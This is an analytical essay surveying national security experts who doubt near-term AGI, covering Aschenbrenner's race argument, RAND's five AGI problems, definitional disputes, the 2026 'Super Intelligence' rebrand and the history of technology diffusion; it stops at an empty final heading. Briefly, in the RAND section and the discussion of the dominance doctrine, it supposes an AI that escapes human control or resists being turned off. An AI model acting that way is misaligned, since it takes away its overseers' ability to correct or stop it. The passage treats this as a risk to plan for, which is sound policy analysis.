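# National security skeptics of near-term AGI and their arguments

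## Who the skeptics are and what they dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Writers set the threshold differently, and the differences matter to the argument. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of their leaders have told the US government that AGI is close. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2025) recount in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Donald Trump days before his second inauguration to expect AGI within the presidential term. A congressional commission on China had already called for an AGI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb.

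National security skeptics are people who work in or study defense or security and doubt that AGI is near, that it would settle the contest between great powers, or that governments should build policy around it. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign policy think tank, was an early skeptic. That September it called claims of imminent superintelligence "speculative and technically disputed" and worried that acting on them would divert resources from more certain problems with AI. It also conceded that nobody can prove or disprove that superintelligence will ever exist, so policymakers have to work from assumptions either way.

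### The view under dispute

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the boldest statement of the view the skeptics reject. According to an unofficial digest, *Summary of Situational Awareness*, the first half of his argument is that AI will be able to do any remote job by about 2027 if computing power, spending and algorithmic progress stay on trend. Those systems would then speed up AI research, leading to vastly superhuman systems about a year later.

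The second half of the argument is military, and Aschenbrenner makes it in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of the essay. He expects a state with superintelligence to have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night, who would compress a century of progress in weapons into less than a decade. His example of a 20- to 30-year technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the US-led coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might suffice if AI improves fast enough.

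He extends this to nuclear-armed rivals, arguing that better sensors would find their submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage their forces on the ground, and robot factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for each missile. He is claiming that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could override every rival. Since he also thinks China could catch up by building faster and stealing the labs' secrets, he concludes that the United States must race and win.

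Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the "dominance doctrine" and find versions of it in the writings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among others. They note that it tacitly assumes the winner can control what it has built. Some people reject that assumption and expect superintelligence to escape human control altogether. They too deny that the first country to build it would come out on top, but they are hardly skeptics about AGI, since they largely share the dominance camp's expectations about how soon it will arrive.

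Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the limits of science or the "many frictions that could slow things down". He thinks this uncertainty matters little, because the coalition's technological lead was enough to win the Gulf War in 1991 without being godlike. But much of the skeptics' case is about those frictions. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons and far less industry than a great power, so the war is good evidence of what a technological lead does to a weaker state, but much less so for a peer.

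RAND, a research organization that works extensively for the US military, has made a more cautious case, and I​t is harder to answer.

 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd set it out in a February 2025 paper, and Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, took it to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that March. He gave no date for AGI. Its pace was uncertain and "hotly debated", he said, but it was plausible, and the consequences were large enough that the government should plan for it. He asked the senators what the government would do if, within a few years, a lab announced a model that could match a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human ones. His five problems are these:

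1. AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind.
2. It might shift the balance of power as militaries adopt it at scale, for instance by changing whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them.
3. It might coach people without expertise through the steps of making dangerous weapons, including malware.
4. It might become autonomous enough to count as an actor in its own right, and in the extreme case resist human attempts to turn it off.
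5. The pursuit of AGI might destabilize relations between states, because governments will act on what they believe their rivals can do.

Only the first of these looks much like Aschenbrenner's picture. On the second, Mitre is close to the skeptics. He told the subcommittee that adopting a new technology has mattered more in military history than getting to the breakthrough first, citing a 2010 book by Horowitz. The fifth could happen even if AGI never arrives. Doubting that AGI will come by 2027 therefore answers Aschenbrenner but not yet RAND, whose argument holds even at a fairly low probability, as long as the stakes are high and planning takes few resources. Mitre asked for only modest planning, which included officials who understand the technology, experiments with military uses, and contingency plans for events such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead.

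Others in the defense world go further than RAND. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University article, Zweibelson (2026) argues that AGI's emergence within a decade demands a new philosophy of war, both to win the race and to survive its aftermath.

### Timing, decisiveness and priority

The skeptics make three claims: AGI is not near (the timing claim), it would not settle great-power rivalry if it came (the decisiveness claim), and policy should put usable AI first (the priority claim). Evidence against one does not necessarily refute the others. If a lab built AGI tomorrow, the timing claim would be false, but the decisiveness claim could still be true.

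Alex Weisiger, an associate professor of political science at the University of Pennsylvania, is the clearest example of a skeptic who disputes the size of the advantage AGI would bring but not when it will arrive. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he writes that he is not equipped to judge how likely imminent AGI is. He assumes it arrives and argues from the record of modern war that the first country to have it would gain real advantages, but smaller ones than people expect. If he is right, states have less reason to race in secret or to attack a rival that is about to develop AGI.

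Jon Lindsay, an associate professor at Georgia Tech who works on cybersecurity and international affairs, puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero" in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). By AGI he means a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas. That is a higher bar than RAND's human-level performance across a wide variety of tasks, so his estimate does not directly contradict Mitre's "plausible". He still expects military AI to have an important role and a long, complicated future.

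Horowitz and Kahn argue mainly about what officials should prioritize. Horowitz directs Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, and served as a deputy assistant secretary of defense in the Biden administration. Kahn is a senior research analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to her biography at Lawfare, a national security publication. They make a mild claim about timing, that superintelligence was unlikely to be imminent given the limits of the systems of 2025. They mainly want the government to adopt AI faster, through AI training for public employees, better government data systems and billions of dollars in procurement. They say explicitly that officials should not stop thinking about AGI.

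Craig Martell, who served as the Pentagon's first chief digital and artificial intelligence officer from 2022 to 2024, publicly warned that language models might not be reliable enough for military use. Jon Rosenwasser, a former chief financial officer of the US intelligence community, argues in *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* (2026) that Washington misdiagnoses its competition with Beijing when it assumes a decisive race for AGI.

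The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank in Washington, has published commentaries that disagree with one another. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) makes almost only the priority claim, arguing that AGI is an arbitrary term and that America lacks a careful strategy for deploying AI. *The Modern Mythology of AI* (July 2026) holds that AI "can't replicate actual thought", which if true would rule out AGI on most definitions. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that no one knows whether AGI is possible, but still calls for precautions against the worst outcomes.

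That last commentary exposes a gap in some skeptical arguments, since uncertainty about timing does not by itself establish the priority claim. A skeptic also has to show that preparing for AGI would displace something valuable, or that the preparation can wait. Kannegieter made part of the second argument in an early reply to Aschenbrenner, published in Lawfare in August 2024, which argued that even a ten-year delay changes which policies make sense. This seems right about crash programs, which are wasteful if they start a decade early. It is less persuasive about contingency plans of the kind Mitre described, which take few resources to draw up and revise.

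### Sprinters, marathoners and skeptics

Joseph Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, sorts the field differently. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, August 2025) divides people who work on AI and national security into three camps.

Sprinters believe that AGI is imminent and that the first country to obtain it will hold an enduring, probably permanent advantage. Webster puts Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk in this camp, along with Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI. Marathoners expect AI to improve incrementally and reshape one sector after another. They don't expect AGI by 2030 and think it may never arrive. In their view, the contest depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors into everyday use across an economy or a military. Webster considers this the dominant camp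 among experts in both the United States and China, and many of the Americans he names are China specialists. Those he calls skeptics think AGI is decades away if it comes at all, and they compare the AI boom to the dot-com bubble. His examples are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, none of whom works primarily on defense.

The camps would spend money differently. Webster puts federal spending on AI research and development at $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, compared with $109 billion of private investment in the US in 2024, and asks whether federal spending should rise sharply. Sprinters would rank AGI above every other long-term security investment. Webster thinks this could mean cutting back or even scrapping the next fighter jet or attack submarine. Marathoners would concentrate on running existing models in more places and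 at lower cost. Skeptics would buy ships and long-range weapons, and would want evidence that AI is useful before paying for it.

Webster sides with the marathoners, mainly because their approach lets the government scale up or down as evidence comes in. He respects the sprinters, noting that AI had consistently advanced faster than experts forecast and that some of the arguments for AGI before 2030 were exceptionally good. He is most critical of the skeptics. If they are wrong, he argues, the United States falls behind in a technology whose benefits compound, with few hedges in place. To show how quickly AI can change, he notes that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, fell 280-fold in about two years.

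By this sorting, most national security skeptics are marathoners. Horowitz and Kahn urge Washington to treat competition with China "like a marathon, not a sprint", and they want more spending on AI adoption. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) recommends a national strategy for an "AI diffusion marathon", so the view also has supporters at the organization that told senators to plan for AGI. Martell's job at the Pentagon was largely to get AI into use. Webster's warning about underinvestment therefore doesn't apply to most of these skeptics, who doubt near-term AGI but still want the military to have a great deal of AI.

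Lindsay is harder to place because his near-zero odds and fear of a financial crash match Webster's skeptics, but his expectation of steadily growing military automation does not. Weisiger fits none of the camps, because the scheme ties the date of AGI to its effects and he takes a position only on the effects. The three claims are therefore a better guide than the three camps to what a skeptic would have to give up if AI advanced quickly.

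People on both sides have worked on the same project despite their disagreement. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues wrote *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) for a joint RAND and Perry World House project whose editors included Horowitz, Mitre and Predd.

The skeptics' evidence varies in kind and quality. They draw on the history of how technologies such as electricity spread, on earlier defense technologies that disappointed, and on the war in Ukraine. They also cite tests and incidents in which AI failed, the financial interests of the companies that promote AGI, and the competition for defense budgets. Some use the theory of preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later, to argue that belief in AGI is itself dangerous. Forecasts, surveys and AI's actual progress can help show whether the timing claim was right, and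 official records can help show whether governments listened. But Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, describe the threshold to AGI as "unknown, potentially unknowable", and if they are right, there is a more basic conceptual problem, because any claim about whether AGI is near is hard to test.

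## Whether AGI is defined well enough to plan around

Mitre and Predd want the government to prepare for AGI even though they doubt that anyone can identify the threshold for it. Several skeptics think this doubt undermines the preparation, because if officials can't agree on what AGI is, they can't know when to act or tell afterwards whether acting helped.

### How the definitions differ

OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 charter. CNAS described AGI differently in *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (July 2025) and *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025). Senator Mike Rounds proposed a legal definition in *S. 2604* (2025), a Senate bill to set up a Pentagon committee on AGI. Congress included a similar committee in Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defense act but left out his definition. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section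 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), mentions AGI four times without explaining the term.

| Source | What counts as AGI | Do the best models of late 2026 qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | No |
| CNAS, July 2025 | Outperforming humans "across nearly all tasks" | No |
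| CNAS, December 2025 | Performing "a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human expert levels" | Probably |
| U.S. Senate bill | "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" | Arguable either way |
| Section 1535 | No definition | No answer |

The best models of late 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But they can't wire a house or nurse a patient, so they fall short of OpenAI's definition, which covers all economically valuable work, much of it physical. They fall further short of "nearly all tasks". The December wording is easier to meet because it requires only a wide range of cognitive tasks. Expert-level mathematics and programming, and competent work in law, medicine and translation, seem wide enough to meet it, though one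 could object that the models are strongest where a computer can check the answer.

Rounds's definition depends on the words "potential" and "most". A model that could match people with better tools or more training arguably has the potential already. There is no agreed list of cognitive tasks from which to count a majority, and the bill doesn't specify whether the human in the comparison is an average adult or a specialist. Careful lawyers could therefore disagree about whether AGI exists today under this definition.

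Section 1535 directs the committee to make policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve AGI, but the meaning of "existing" is unclear. If it refers to December 2025, when the law took effect, the leading models of late 2026 already qualify. If it refers to whatever exists when someone reads the law, no system can qualify once it has been built. The section defines only AI in general, using a definition from the fiscal 2019 defense act that is broad enough to include ordinary machine learning.

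Better drafting would fix some of this, but the definitions also measure different things. OpenAI's is about economic output, which matters to a labor department. A military planner has more reason to worry about a model that can break into well-defended networks, and such a model could be a serious threat even if it could not nurse a patient. So a planner who used OpenAI's definition and correctly concluded that AGI had not arrived could still be unprepared for that threat.

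### The missing trigger

A contingency plan ties an action to an event, so officials have to be able to recognize the event early enough for the action to help. Someone also has to be able to judge afterwards whether the plan was worth the money. The skeptics argue that AGI is unsuitable as such an event because people who look at the same system will disagree about whether it is AGI. If so, officials would have no clear way to tell when to start a plan to respond to AGI, or when a program to reach it first was finished.

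Narayanan and Kapoor developed the idea in their 2025 essay *AGI Is Not a Milestone*. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test in 1945 left no doubt that it worked or that it mattered. They see no equivalent event for AGI. If AGI is defined by what a system can do in the lab, knowing that a system qualifies does little to predict its effects on the world, which depend on how people use it. If AGI is defined by its effects, such as a transformed economy, people will recognize it only in hindsight. They conclude that businesses would not know how to plan, or policymakers how to react, based on a company's announcement of AGI.

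This is the most careful version of the argument, but besides its claims about definitions, it assumes that powerful AI has its effects gradually, through wide adoption. That is plausible for most of the economy but less so for cyberattacks, where one team with access to one model could do serious damage in a week. A government may get no warning of such threats other than a lab result.

JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, mainly on defense, raised a related difficulty in a 2017 report for the Pentagon, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*. The group observed that successes in AI keep shifting the boundary between existing AI and hoped-for AGI. For example, many people saw chess as a sign of general intelligence until a computer beat the world champion, and afterwards it looked like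 a narrow skill.

The shifting boundary between AGI and ordinary AI is a problem for planners and also for skeptics who claim that AGI is not near. If each new success counts as ordinary AI once machines achieve it, that claim will remain true whatever they learn to do, and it will be useless to a defense ministry. Lindsay mostly avoids this problem by stating his standard for AGI, but that standard is so high that AI could become extremely dangerous long before meeting it.

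In its July commentary, CNAS called it "a good thing" that the White House's newly published AI Action Plan did not mention AGI, since the term was relevant "perhaps to industry insiders" but not to the main questions of national policy. The plan is decent evidence that a government can write an AI strategy without the term. But it also called for federal experts to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, which was some of the preparation that people who worry about AGI were asking for.

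### Preparing without a trigger

Governments often plan for things they can't define precisely. US agencies prepare for terrorist attacks even though they work under several legal definitions of terrorism, which differ on marginal cases but agree on the central ones. AGI has a central case too. If a system could do any job that a person can do at a computer, as well as the best people do it, most of the disagreement about whether it was AGI would disappear, although a strict reader of OpenAI's charter might still object. The analogy is limited because AGI planners have no past cases to learn from, as terrorism planners do, and they would be starting late if they waited for the central case to arrive.

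CNAS offered a better reply in its December commentary, which accepts that no one knows how to define AGI. It points out that a system able to modify its own algorithms might improve so quickly that it passed from AGI to superintelligence before people recognized it. If that is possible, the lack of a visible trigger is a reason to take precautions beforehand. A skeptic can fairly answer that nobody has shown such a rapid transition to be likely, but that is an empirical claim about how AI develops, and the definitional argument was supposed to work without one.

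Planners can also replace the term "AGI" with specific capabilities they can test for, as frontier labs have done in their safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set a "Critical" threshold for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Anthropic's policy of the same year had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Each threshold is tied to safeguards, so reaching it changes what the company has to do. By early December 2026, both companies had reported reaching thresholds of this kind. Most of Mitre's five problems can be restated this way. For example, his hypothetical model that matches a million top programmers would reach a cyber threshold whether or not anyone called it AGI.

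Thresholds still require judgment. Somebody has to decide which parts of an entry-level researcher's job count, and a company that decides for itself has an interest in the answer. Thresholds also cover only the dangers that someone anticipated, whereas a broad term like AGI is attractive because it also includes dangers nobody anticipated. Even so, thresholds answer most of the argument about triggers, because they give officials events to watch for, and outsiders can check at least some of them. The skeptics are right that "AGI" is a poor trigger, but that doesn't mean governments can't prepare for the systems people use the word to describe.

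### The "super intelligence" label

In September 2026 the US government made the vocabulary harder to use by deciding to call AI "Super Intelligence". Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (2026) traces the campaign to July 2025, when Donald Trump said at the launch of the AI Action Plan that the technology was not artificial but "pure genius". On September 19, 2026 he asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme Intelligence". "Superior" won with 41 percent of more than 64,000 votes, according to Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026). Three days later Trump told the United Nations that US documents would say "Super Intelligence", which had not been an option in the poll.

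A week after the speech, Trump made "super intelligence" the executive branch's official term for AI in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the definition, which is the US Code's existing definition of artificial intelligence. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set, which includes spam filters. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in the statute.

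Agencies adopted the label quickly, if unevenly. *State Department orders staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that applied the label to emails, speeches, websites and official titles. The Pentagon renamed Martell's former office the Super Intelligence Office. In the announcement, which Soldier Systems (2026) reposted, officials said that existing programs would continue uninterrupted under the new name. Giella found "AI" in half of the 12 projects listed in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence for science".

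The White House argued that the new name was more accurate because frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate separate aspects of human intelligence. This is a reasonable description of the best models but a poor one of most of the software that the definition covers. In the defense press, Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, noted that the phrase was already a term of art, and Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, was more sympathetic, telling Giella that the term reflects where the technology is already heading. Even on that view, the name describes AI's direction rather than what agencies use today. Litt (2026), in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, objected that the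 usual language already puts too much weight on "intelligence" and too little on "artifice".

The ambiguity affects arguments about policy. "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins", Trump said in remarks that Hendrix quotes. If he meant superintelligence as the labs use the word, his view is close to Aschenbrenner's. If he meant AI in general, many marathoners could agree with much of it. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence, but under the official definition, a ban on "Super Intelligence" would also cover spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would reserve the term for frontier language models that are near or past "the high bar of super intelligence". That would keep superintelligence distinct from AI in general, but he didn't say how to measure the bar.

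### Vague terms and timing

AI can become as capable as people at one task after another while experts argue about when it qualifies as AGI. The lack of an agreed definition is a good reason to distrust a forecast or spending program without a test for success, but it is not evidence that AI is improving slowly.

The lack of an agreed definition also limits what skeptics can claim. Someone who thinks AGI is too vague to plan around can't consistently add that it is decades away without first choosing a definition. The claim that AGI is not near may already be false under the wording in CNAS's December commentary. Under OpenAI's definition, it was still true in late 2026 and could stay true as long as robots remain clumsy. Under Lindsay's, it could stay true through almost any advance short of a machine that is better than people at everything. Once someone chooses a definition, the disagreement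 is about how fast AI improves and, for definitions based on economic or military effects, how fast people put it to use.

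## What history shows about how fast new technologies spread

Skeptics look at how long earlier technologies took to spread because nobody can observe how long a country takes to put AGI to use. They argue that countries gained power by spreading important technologies widely, usually over decades, and that inventing them first mattered much less. If the same is true of AI, the United States could build AGI first and still lose ground to a rival that made better use of weaker systems. Henry Farrell, a political scientist who doubts that AGI is close, writes in *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Programmable Mutter) that national security officials had come to share Silicon Valley's belief in the importance of being first.

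### Ding's theory of great powers

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives the most developed version of the skeptics' argument in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology across the whole economy. Such technologies change many sectors but need many follow-on inventions to do so. Wellisz explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), a review for the International Monetary Fund, that Ding is arguing against the theory that countries rise by dominating a few leading industries.

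The two theories differ on the late nineteenth century, when the United States overtook Britain as the most productive economy. If leading industries decided the matter, Germany should have taken that place. It led the most advanced industry of the time, with chemical companies that made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and its universities were among the best in science. Ding attributes the American lead to machine tools, the powered machines that cut metal parts to exact sizes. American gun makers had used them to produce interchangeable parts, and makers of sewing machines, farm equipment, bicycles and eventually cars adopted the same method. Industry settled on standards for things like screw threads, which helped techniques move from one trade to the next. American colleges also trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, so although Germany had better chemists, the United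 States had more people who could get a new machine running in an ordinary factory. For AI, Ding concludes that a country should train many people who can apply it, as well as a few who can advance it.

The case is good evidence that a country can rise without leading in the most advanced science. It is weaker evidence that diffusion caused the rise, because the United States also had a huge home market, cheap resources and millions of immigrants. In a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding said his book did not claim to explain everything about why Britain had become a great power earlier. He was asking how technology contributed, if it was the driving force. Daniel Drezner titled his review "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions" in the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The book also relies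 on a small sample of three industrial revolutions.

Ding and Allan Dafoe extend the theory to armed forces in *Engines of Power*. They object that scholars of military innovation mostly treat AI as a narrow advance, like nuclear weapons or the aircraft carrier. They expect a general-purpose technology to affect militaries more broadly and after a longer delay. They also expect much of the benefit to go to countries whose civilian industry is already good at using it.

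### Why some militaries adopt and others don't

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the 2010 book that Mitre cited to the senators, Horowitz argued that once militaries know about an innovation, whether they adopt it depends mostly on how much it costs and how much they have to change their organizations. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, his terms for the two factors are financial intensity and organizational capital.

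Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, uses the aircraft carrier to show how slowly a military technology can spread. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships and mainly wanted carriers so that aircraft could spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could be a mobile airfield that struck on its own. Even after the idea was obvious, few navies could put it into practice. Carriers are very expensive, and their crews have to launch and recover aircraft while coordinating with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018, China had worked on carrier operations for 20 years and was only starting to become competent.

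The British, American and Japanese navies all underestimated carriers between the wars, the British most and the Japanese least. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* adds that US carrier aviation was fragile and lacked a settled doctrine at first, and that the navy learned much of what it needed in combat. Japan adopted carriers very well but still lost the war, largely because American shipyards could replace losses and Japanese ones couldn't. Adopting a technology well can matter more than inventing it, but may still not be enough to beat a much bigger economy.

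Horowitz thought the speed at which military AI spread would depend heavily on where it came from. Commercial technology spreads fast because companies everywhere want to copy it, and trained software takes far less computing power to run than to create. If military AI resembled commercial AI, rivals would catch up quickly. If it required secret defense research, or computing that few countries could afford, the leader could stay ahead for longer. He also expected militaries to accept AI that helped with existing jobs, such as sorting drone video, and to resist AI that threatened the standing of groups such as fighter pilots. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz leans toward the view that rivals will catch up quickly, arguing that because AI is a general-purpose technology, going first will bring a limited advantage in most areas.

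Ding and Horowitz both doubt that a country would gain much by inventing AGI first, but for different reasons. Ding expects AI to spread slowly within each economy, whereas Horowitz's argument that leads will be short depends on AI spreading quickly between countries. They can both be right, since a rival might copy a model in months and then take twenty years to reorganize its economy around it. But skeptics who cite both should say which kind of spread they mean, because evidence that rivals copy quickly supports Horowitz, while evidence that companies reorganize quickly would weaken Ding's argument.

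### How American factories took up electricity

Around 1990 the economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of slow diffusion. Economists were puzzled that productivity was growing so slowly while computers were improving so fast. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David answered that electric power had also been slow to raise productivity.

Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and it probably first drove machinery in a US factory a year later. The figures below come from Devine's 1982 study, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

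| Year | Electric share of power driving factory machines | Factory output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

Electricity took about 36 years to supply half the power. Over that time, output per hour grew 12 to 15 percent a decade, with no sign of a speedup, and then rose 72 percent in the 1920s.

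Much of the delay had to do with factory layout. In a steam-powered plant, one engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor under the ceiling. Belts connected the shafts to the machines below, so the machines had to stand in rows along them. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

At first factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later they divided machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally they gave every machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-story buildings and shut down one section without stopping the rest. Devine found that the energy savings were slight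 compared with the gains from reorganizing production.

Factory owners had good reasons to delay electrification. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, point out that it didn't pay to scrap old plants that still worked. Power from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914, partly because utilities had escaped regulation by city governments. Labor also became expensive when mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the 1920s real hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Productivity growth then sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation. The forty-year delay could have been considerably shorter or longer with different wages, power prices or politics, so one country's experience doesn't establish a natural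 waiting time for general-purpose technologies.

David's comparison held up fairly well for computers. US productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, though it slowed again about a decade later.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* applies this history to AI. They consider electricity and the internet normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), announcing a talk by Narayanan on the essay, summarized their view as saying that AI's effects will unfold slowly even if they are transformative.

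The essay distinguishes between inventing AI methods, applying them in products, and getting people to use those products. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is application, and getting law firms to use the tool is adoption. A lab may need only months to train a better model, but the toolmaker then has to stop the tool from making up court cases, and law firms have to change how they check work, train junior lawyers and bill clients.

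In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, Narayanan further divides adoption into early use and adaptation, when people and organizations change how they work. He expects limits on speed at every stage and cites factory electrification as the precedent. He also warns that one can't tell from tests of an AI model whether products built on it are useful. He and Kapoor deny that AGI is a milestone because, on most definitions, it would be an achievement only in the invention stage.

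### Adoption by late 2026

AI has spread among individuals far faster than electricity spread among factories. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, less than four years after it released ChatGPT.

Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. A quarter of US businesses were using it, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, although the share was above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16 percent used it daily. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey from August, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent.

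The share of businesses that use AI is not directly comparable to the share of factory power that was electric. A business can count as a user if a few employees draft emails with AI, whereas the factory figure measures how much of the work electricity did. Any comparison of speed also depends on the starting date. Electricity reached a quarter of factory power in 1909, 26 years after the first motors. AI took four years to reach a quarter of businesses if the count starts with ChatGPT, which is more than six times as fast, but fourteen years if it starts with the 2012 breakthroughs in image recognition.

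The profit figure is even harder to interpret. Flat profits could mean that companies are still fitting AI into old routines, like the owners who connected electric motors to their old shafts, or that AI is a disappointment. Profits can also stay flat despite real gains, because companies that all cut costs at once may have to pass the savings on to customers. The figure is evidence against the view that capable models would transform most businesses within a year or two, but it is much weaker evidence about the next ten years.

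### Where the comparison may fail

Nuclear weapons transformed world politics without spreading widely. The United States had only a few bombs in 1945, and nobody had to retrain a workforce for them to matter. CNAS (2018) argued that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a nuclear device. That seems right about AI in general, but a general-purpose technology can still produce a particular weapon, such as the crippling cyberattack that Mitre lists. Horowitz's theory allows for such cases, since he expects leads to last longer when a technology is expensive and purely military. The skeptics' better reply is that even the bomb had limits, since the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

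AI also spreads through networks that already exist. Electricity needed power stations, wires and eventually new buildings, but people can use AI on phones and computers they already own, and a company can often switch to a better model in an afternoon. This probably explains most of the difference between AI's rapid growth to 1.2 billion users and the electric motor's slow start, and it suggests that AI will spread faster than electricity did. Existing networks do less to speed up adaptation, because a company still has to decide who checks the AI's work and who is responsible for its mistakes. Easy delivery also helps rivals catch up, unless the leader keeps its best models to itself.

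A more serious problem for the skeptics is that capable AI might do the adapting itself. Electric motors could not redesign factories, but an AI that could do the work of engineers and managers could write the connecting software, revise procedures and train staff. Each improvement in AI would then also speed up its adoption. The best models of late 2026 can already do much of the programming.

Electrification offers a partial answer, because lack of know-how was not the main obstacle. Devine recounts that in 1891 an engineer named H. C. Spaulding urged the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to replace long shafts with wires and give each group of machines its own motor. Many owners did not go further and give each machine a motor until the 1920s. They were waiting for cheap power, for money to invest and for old plants to wear out, and a brilliant adviser could have done little to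 speed these up. Armies and hospitals today have similar reasons to wait, including budgets, regulators and legal liability. But a software company has no old plant to wear out, and founders can build a new company around AI from the start. Rapid adaptation is therefore easiest to imagine in software, finance and cyber operations, and hardest in shipyards.

CSET's *National Power After AI* warns that strategists can go wrong by assuming that whoever uses AI most and soonest will win. It argues that adopters take on new vulnerabilities and accident risks, and that AI may change how nations create power. If machines could replace most workers, for example, a large population might add much less to a nation's power than it does now.

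### What past technologies can prove

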